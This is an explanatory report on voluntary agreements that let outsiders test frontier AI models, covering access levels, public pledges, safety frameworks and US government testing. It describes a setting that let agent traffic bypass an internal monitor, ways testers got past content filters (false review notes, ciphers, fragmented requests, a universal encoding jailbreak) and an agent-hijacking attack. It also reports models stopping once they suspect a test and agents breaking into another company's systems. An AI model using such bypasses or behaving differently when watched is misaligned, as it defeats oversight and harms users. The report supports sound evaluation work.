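# Voluntary agreements to let outsiders test frontier AI models, and how they could be extended to an international body

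## What external evaluation is and what an access agreement settles

External evaluation of frontier AI means having outsiders examine the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier developers run their own safety tests before releasing a model. Since 2023, several of them have also let outside bodies test their models, often before public release (pre-deployment testing). For most of that time, no law required this. An access agreement between the developer and the evaluator sets out which model the evaluator can test, when, how deeply and under what confidentiality terms.

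*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside testing because a company's own staff can overlook risks they never thought to look for, and because commercial pressure to release can push safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. The paper also reports that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then addressed. But the developer holds the model, the logs and the data, so it largely decides what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays and what the public hears, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

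### The evaluators and what they examine

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In May 2026, NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

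Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and attacks. NIST's agreements allow testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that companies may lack the data or expertise on these subjects. Other countries have institutes too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They work together on measurement methods.

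The field is small outside government. Brundage and colleagues name four private evaluators: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, both non-profits; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Irregular, a security firm. Large commercial firms entered later. In 2026, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture set up an evaluation practice, which Kalkar and colleagues classify as an arrangement that a developer commissions and pays for.

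A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm, such as breaking into a computer network. A propensity test checks whether the model misbehaves without being asked to, for example by deceiving its user or cheating on a task. In a safeguard test, the evaluator acts as an attacker and tries to get a harmful answer past the model's training and filters. Some evaluators examine the company itself, including how it monitors the AI agents its staff use.

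To measure a model's capability, an evaluator wants its safeguards off, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. Testing the safeguards themselves requires the version the public will get, with all of them on. Neither kind of test can prove a model safe because, as Brundage and colleagues stress, the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

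External evaluations also differ in what the developer wants from the outsider. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses: checking the company's own tests, examining its safety claims by other methods, and adding expertise or staff. An evaluator who checks the company's tests may rerun one in which the model fell just short of a danger threshold, or judge whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or skill at solving puzzles. This is useful, but the company has already chosen where to look, while evaluators who bring their own methods can choose for themselves. A statement that "third parties" tested a model can therefore refer to very different amounts of scrutiny.

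An audit covers more than a test. Brundage and colleagues, who propose four levels of assurance for audits, define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. If a developer advertises a filter against requests for help with weapons, a tester tries to get such help from the model. An auditor may do that too, but will also check whether the filter runs on every product, who is allowed to switch it off, and whether the published error rate matches the logs. A test result applies only to the version and setting tested, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators reassess whenever the developer releases an update.

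### How deep the access goes

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it in a month. An outside evaluator wants to know whether Heron can break into a company network without human help, and has prepared 100 practice break-ins for it to attempt.

At the shallowest level of access, the evaluator sends Heron the tasks through an interface and reads the responses, much as a customer would. Heron completes 10 tasks and refuses 60. Ten is a poor estimate of how many it can do, because nobody can tell how many of the 60 it could have completed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three formal levels. It adds that queries alone cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the score depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting.

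Next the developer supplies a version of Heron without the training that makes it refuse, and turns off the filters around it. This version attempts all 100 tasks and completes 35. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The drawback is that a version of Heron that breaks into networks on request would be worth stealing, so the agreement also has to cover the evaluator's own security.

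If the evaluator can also read Heron's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, they can begin to explain the 65 failures. In some, Heron did not know the technique. In others, it was on the right track but ran out of steps. In a few, it wrote that the network looked like a test and stopped trying. Only the missing knowledge is a real limit on what Heron can do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training of OpenAI's o3 model. The paper also warns that a finished model may no longer show a behaviour that was visible midway through training, which is a reason to ask for earlier checkpoints, the versions a developer saves along the way.

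An evaluator may also go beyond asking the model questions and fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on chosen data. When the evaluator trains Heron on records of successful break-ins, the model's score rises to 50. This score is a better guide to the upper limit of Heron's ability, especially if customers will also be able to fine-tune it. With still deeper access, the evaluator may see the probabilities that Heron assigns to each possible next word, or the internal activity that produces them. This makes measurements more precise, but an outsider can also use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design, which developers guard closely.

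Internal documents can change how an evaluator interprets a score. If the developer's engineers got Heron to score 70 by building better tools around it, the evaluator's score of 50 understates the danger. Documents can also cover the training data, known weaknesses in the filters and past incidents. But a developer may share almost nothing. OpenAI once gave METR only a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

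Finally, the evaluator can work inside the company, with a desk, a company laptop and roughly the permissions of an employee. The evaluation can then also cover how the company uses Heron, which may have been writing code and running experiments there for weeks before release. METR first tried this in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and it is hard to see how anyone would have found it through a customer interface. Working inside the company does not guarantee other kinds of access, however. In July and August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face,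 METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved.

Brundage and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that most evaluators had only interface access, and that developers sometimes swapped in a weaker version of a model under heavy load without telling them. Evaluators also have little time. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, which is enough to run existing tests but seldom enough to design new ones. If testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the checkpoint under test increasingly differs from the one released.

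### The forms a promise takes

A developer can promise access in a public pledge, as seven companies did at the White House in July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement terms in that announcement (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). But it said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could still pursue a company that broke its word for deceptive business practices. Another firm, Kelley Drye, called the pledges enforceable, though it conceded that their wording gave the companies some leeway (*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*).

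Reed Smith explains in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* that deception requires a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A flat promise that outsiders will test every model could turn out to be false. Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluation only "as appropriate", and OpenAI's applies "when available and feasible", so both are much harder to break. Even a successful FTC case would not by itself give any evaluator a right to see a model.

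A memorandum of understanding is more specific about the parties but usually no stronger in law. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company undertakes to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding". It does not define "priority" or specify how long before a release access begins. OpenAI committed to less. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, their joint work "may" include expanding the company's existing partnership with the institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* carries the same disclaimer of legal force. If one of these companies refused access, ministers could not sue on the memorandum.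 All three texts leave room for binding agreements alongside them.

A court can enforce a contract against either side, but only as far as its clauses go. The contract can give the evaluator a right of access to particular systems and staff, and a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. It can also require the evaluator to stay silent. Charnock, Williams and colleagues discuss exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. A developer could use such a clause to suppress a bad report without breaching the contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as almost always confidential and negotiated case by case, so outsiders can rarely check for such clauses.

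A company chooses whether to sign a code, but public authorities are involved in the code itself. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake to have qualified independent evaluators test their models under stated conditions. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, which gives outsiders a figure to hold the company to. It also spells out duties under the EU's AI Act, a binding law that a regulator can enforce.

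### Six questions for any arrangement

The main terms of any arrangement for outside testing, whatever its legal form, are who tests, when and how deeply they test, what is published, what happens if the result is bad, and who can stop the testing.

An access agreement settles who tests the model, including who picks and pays the tester. The standard warning comes from financial auditing, where Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen 25 million dollars for auditing and 27 million for consulting. The agreement also settles when testing happens. A developer that invites evaluators case by case can choose moments when it expects good results. A fixed schedule or an agreed trigger, such as a serious incident, makes this harder. Testing just before release also comes too late for anything the model has already done inside the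 company. The depth of testing depends on which of Heron's successive steps the agreement covers, how many days it allows, and whether it gives evaluators some assurance that the model they test is the one in use.

What is published can range from nothing, to a bare notice that a review took place, to a detailed report with the evidence. The redaction clause is especially important. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted a similar arrangement once, when they gave METR non-public information for a report it could publish without their approval.

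Most arrangements are weakest on what happens after a bad result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how to act on outside findings. An agreement could let the evaluator take a serious concern to a senior safety official at the company, to its board or to a government. Without such a provision, the developer can read the report and release the model anyway.

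The developer can usually stop the testing, and it can benefit from that power without using it. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, a problem that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) traces through earlier studies. Invited evaluators have more protection while the agreement lasts, but they need the company's goodwill to test its next model, and they know this when they write up their findings on the current one.

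## The public pledges of 2023 and 2024 and how far they were kept

The first promises to let outsiders test frontier models were public pledges. Seven American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Governments and companies reached an understanding on testing at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain that November. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. All three texts mention outside testing, but none gives a specific evaluator the right to test a given model by a set date.

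### What the pledges promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The companies also commit to developing a testing regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases" of models that the pledge covers. The wording is firm, but the companies did not say how much of the testing outsiders would do or who would audit them, as the Associated Press pointed out in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). The commitment itself also doesn't require testing to happen before release, although the summary that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, circulated that week promised testing "before their release",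 and the preamble treats external testing as part of making a product safe before launch.

The biggest loophole is the scope. The July text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without any outside testing and still keep its word. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. This brought in companies that trailed the frontier, but it still didn't cover a cheaper version of an existing flagship. In both versions, the companies intend the commitments to last only until regulation covers much the same issues.

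At Bletchley, the promises came mainly from governments. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that meeting, governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which is weaker than accepting a duty. The participants agreed that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but governments only "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The companies acknowledged a responsibility to test their own models but did not commit to handing them over to anyone else.

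The Bletchley statement also gives each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries". Most frontier developers are American, so this role falls mainly to the US government. Other governments can take part through collaboration "as appropriate", provided they have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". A country where millions of people use a model still has its ordinary responsibility to protect them, but the statement gives it no access to the model.

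The Seoul text is the most detailed of the three. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the sixteen signatories, who include G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. In the opening paragraphs, they affirm a commitment to current best practice, "including: internal and external red-teaming of frontier AI models and systems". There is no "as appropriate" here. But the numbered commitments that follow are weaker:

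- Under paragraph I, companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it. They "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate".
- Under paragraph VII, they will be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.
- Under paragraph VIII, they will explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing their models. A company that replies "not at all" has kept this promise.

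Two other commitments in the text are easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it would handle severe risks, by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it would set itself.

### Checking the White House commitments

Apple joined the White House commitments in July 2024, bringing the number of signatories to sixteen. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how many of their promises these companies could show they had kept. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480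 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The average for red-teaming was 35%, lower than for most commitments. Eight companies got the point for external red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the pledge. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing information with government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

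Earning a point does not require much. Anthropic earned the one for external red-teaming by working with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. The point shows that some outside testing happened, but not how long it lasted, which version of the model the testers had, or whether they had access before its public release.

A zero is just as hard to interpret, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything. A company could keep the others without publishing evidence of it and score badly. The scorers could also miss evidence. They gave Amazon a zero for external red-teaming because they found "no relevant evidence", yet a few rows further down they note that Amazon reports using external red-teaming, though without giving the results.

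Some of the averages rest on a single judgement. For the security of model weights (the files that contain the trained model), Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has 0% in one count and 100% in the other. Companies can also get points without taking any action. Anthropic got all four points for watermarking because it makes no audio or image models, though without them its score falls only from 80% to 77%. Many corrections of this kind would not change the broad pattern, in which a few large developers can document most of what they promised and the rest cannot, but they might change the exact ranking.

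### What the safety frameworks promise about outsiders

The Seoul deadline passed in February 2025 with many companies behind. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most signatories, among them Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Later that year, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with a published framework. Ten of these were original signatories. Another six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. (IBM and Samsung, which also signed at Seoul, appear on neither list.)

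Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it omits, 10% on one it only mentions, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on those it covers more fully. Commitments worded as "we may" score lower than those worded as "we will". Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is deliberately high, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still reach 54%.

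The criteria on outside evaluators produced these results:

| What a framework would have to promise | Best scores among the twelve |
|---|---|
| Outsiders audit or review the company | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Outsiders repeat the company's capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders repeat the tests of its safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders vet or help design the capability tests | No company above 25% |
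| Outsiders verify that protections against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42 25% |
| The company will not interfere with outside findings | 0% for all twelve |

The high scores in the first row need some qualification. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 promises a yearly external audit of its compliance with that framework. Anthropic's promise is narrower than its 75% score suggests, because its reviewers would check whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". OpenAI will have outsiders test its safeguards if it judges that this is necessary and that "high quality third-party testing is available".

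The last row is the most troubling, but the table covers only written promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish one report without their approval. This is not counted because they did not promise in their frameworks to do so again.

A company can also get credit for a promise that it then breaks. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. Companies can also weaken the promises themselves. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no explanation for the change. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The law makes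 the frameworks more than public relations, but it also gives developers a good reason to commit to less.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. According to TIME, it soon opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April a Google product director, Tulsee Doshi, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card after the experimental phase. The card came on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with test results, in which it mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

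Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) argued that the model was almost certainly covered by the White House commitments, under which Google had promised a report on every such release. Fortune also asked Google whether UK AISI had tested the model. Google did not answer, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

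On 29 August PauseAI published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind signed by 63 British parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each model which agencies and other outsiders tested it and when.

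Google denied any breach. A spokesperson told Fortune that its models go through "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). TIME reported that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that UK AISI also received the model, but only after its release on 25 March.

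The lawmakers' best argument rests on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to explain how governments take part. For five months Google would not tell the public whether a government had tested its most capable model, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the paragraph sets no deadline, so Google could reply that it gave its explanation in August. It is also unclear whether a company must explain this for every model or only for its process in general.

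The letter's argument from paragraph I of the Seoul text is weaker. The letter puts "before deploying" and "independent third-party evaluators" in one sentence, as though Google had promised outside testing before release. In the Seoul text, "before deploying" applies to the company's own risk assessment, and outside evaluators appear two sentences later, qualified by "as appropriate". Google therefore broke no clear promise when it gave UK AISI the model late, even though early testing is a large part of the institute's purpose. The Bletchley statement comes closest to ruling out late access, since Google took part in that session and the statement provides that tests "should" happen before deployment as well as after. But it makes governments, not companies, responsible for ensuring that testing happens.

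Google was not alone. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had picked Google because Google DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, 22 days late. It published none for GPT-4.1 because, it said, this was "not a frontier model", as Nolan reports. The Seoul commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so OpenAI had a case for leaving GPT-4.1 out, though it made that judgment itself.

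### The signatories in 2026

The broadest recent assessment is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of reviewers graded nine developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". Because the grades also cover governance, transparency and technical research, a company's grade can change without any change in what outsiders may test. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any one model performs.

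The table sets the index beside the scores from Wang and colleagues and from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Point for external red-teaming | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 21% | 4th of 9 |
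| Microsoft | 73% | No | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | No | 18% | Not graded |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | – | None published | 5th of 9 |
| xAI | Did not sign | – | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | – | None published | F |

The percentages in different columns are not comparable. Microsoft could document most of what it promised in 2023, but its framework commits it to little. Z.ai has published no framework and still ranks above xAI, which has one.

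Companies have done worst at keeping the Seoul promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from its framework in February 2026 and published its reasons at length. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes in public, so it would be difficult to show that Anthropic broke the letter of what it signed. But the change plainly goes against the promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain.

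The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that by February 2025 more companies had joined the sixteen that originally signed at Seoul. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed when SaferAI made its count. Mistral signed but missed the deadline for its framework, and it came last in the 2026 index. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline and no procedure for removing a signatory.

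## The US government's testing agreements with developers

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. None of the public pledges had tied a company to a particular evaluator. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to "major new models" from both companies before and after their public release, and would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement does not specify which models count as major or how long before release the access begins.

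The agreements outlasted the Biden administration, under which they were made. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had led to the institute's creation. Testing continued, but its stated purpose changed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) described the centre's task as protecting the private sector from AI security risks and presented its testing as assistance to American developers.

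On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed. Meta and Amazon, which signed the White House pledge in 2023, were not among the five.

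### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's own staff test a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, and can bring in evaluators from other parts of the government. Some come through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies and that regularly gives feedback on the tests. Which agencies help depends on the subject. When the institute tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped with hacking, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

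The agreements cover classified testing and testing after release. After release, testers can examine things they couldn't before, such as the finished product with its log-ins, web browser and filters.

NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it did not list the models or the results. The public has seen detailed findings from only a few of these evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

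### What the published tests found

The fullest public account of a test under these agreements is probably the one on OpenAI's o1. The US and British institutes tested the model together and gave OpenAI their findings before the company released it on 5 December 2024. NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, came out on 18 December, along with a long technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared o1 with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

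For the hacking tests, the evaluators ran o1 as an agent. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools, ran each command it wrote, returned the output and repeated the cycle. The US institute used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read the transcripts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

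| Test | Institute | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "technical non-expert" level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 46% (36% in the summary) | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
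| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In the first row, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best older model solved 14. The lead is modest, since each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points by the institutes' formula. But it isn't pure noise, because o1 solved every challenge that any older model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could. On most of the other tests, o1 matched the older models or did worse.

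On the apprentice-level challenges, o1 scores ten points below the best older model in the summary but ties with it in the technical report, so one of the figures must be a mistake.

In biology, the US institute found o1 about as good as the older models on multiple-choice research questions, and better when it could use bioinformatics software. The British institute also tested o1 on biology but withheld its results.

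All of these scores may understate o1's abilities. The version tested kept making formatting errors in its commands, which the evaluators could only partly work around, and they spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The summary doesn't mention any change OpenAI made in response, which is unsurprising because a capability score doesn't identify a specific flaw to fix.

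The best evidence that government testing has changed a product comes from two tests of safeguards and product security in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release in July. Its staff found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which the attacker plants instructions that the AI agent follows as if they came from its user. The combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on any website where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed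 the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

The fix was quick, but CAISI built the attack after the product was public, so testing that ended on release day would not have revealed the flaw.

The work with Anthropic concerned its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to detect attempts to get dangerous help from a model. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the filters, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents on known weaknesses, and the filters' scores for each message. An attacker can use these scores to see whether a change of wording brings them closer to getting past the filters.

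The government testers found several ways past the filters. In one, they added a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking fragments. They devised a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests, which encoded the whole exchange so that the filters did not recognise it. Anthropic decided that patching this one method would not be enough and redesigned the safeguards against the whole class of attack. The testers later built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

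These accounts are persuasive about the value of the testing, but both come from the companies. NIST confirmed that CAISI had worked with them on security problems and referred readers to the two blog posts for details. Anthropic doesn't separate the American findings from the British ones or give success rates for the attacks. Each company had fixed, or was working on, every specific weakness it describes. If CAISI found a problem that a developer chose not to fix, the developer would be unlikely to tell the public.

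### Executive Order 14409

Until June 2026, CAISI was developers' main government contact on testing. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the security agencies the leading role in testing models' hacking ability. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The period for government review shrank from 90 days in the May version to 30 in the signed order.

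The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things. One is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The other is a voluntary framework, under which developers can:

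- ask the government whether a model they are building is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose the developer of Heron plans to release the model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. Under the framework, the government could have it as early as 30 January, but the developer could also hand it over on 26 February and still comply. In the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the 20 business days are a minimum.

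The order does not require anyone to take part. Before the May draft, some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before sale. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both the draft and the final order rule that out by stating that nothing in them authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The final order also gives no one a right they could enforce against the government in court.

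The Congressional Research Service sees three ways dangerous models could escape review: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. A fourth is that the threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

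Although the arrangement is voluntary, developers may feel pressure to accept an invitation because the government has already intervened with one company's model. The same briefing mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance with the order.

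### The framework of August 2026

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework had been completed by its deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests would measure frontier models' offensive hacking abilities before their wider release and that talks on the next steps had begun. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start.

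Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York immediately wrote to the White House. They asked how the administration assesses frontier models and what its policy is on limiting access to them, according to MLex's summary of the letter, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The framework was still secret five weeks later, CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September.

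By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, had sued several federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes the suit, including the allegation that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption. Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

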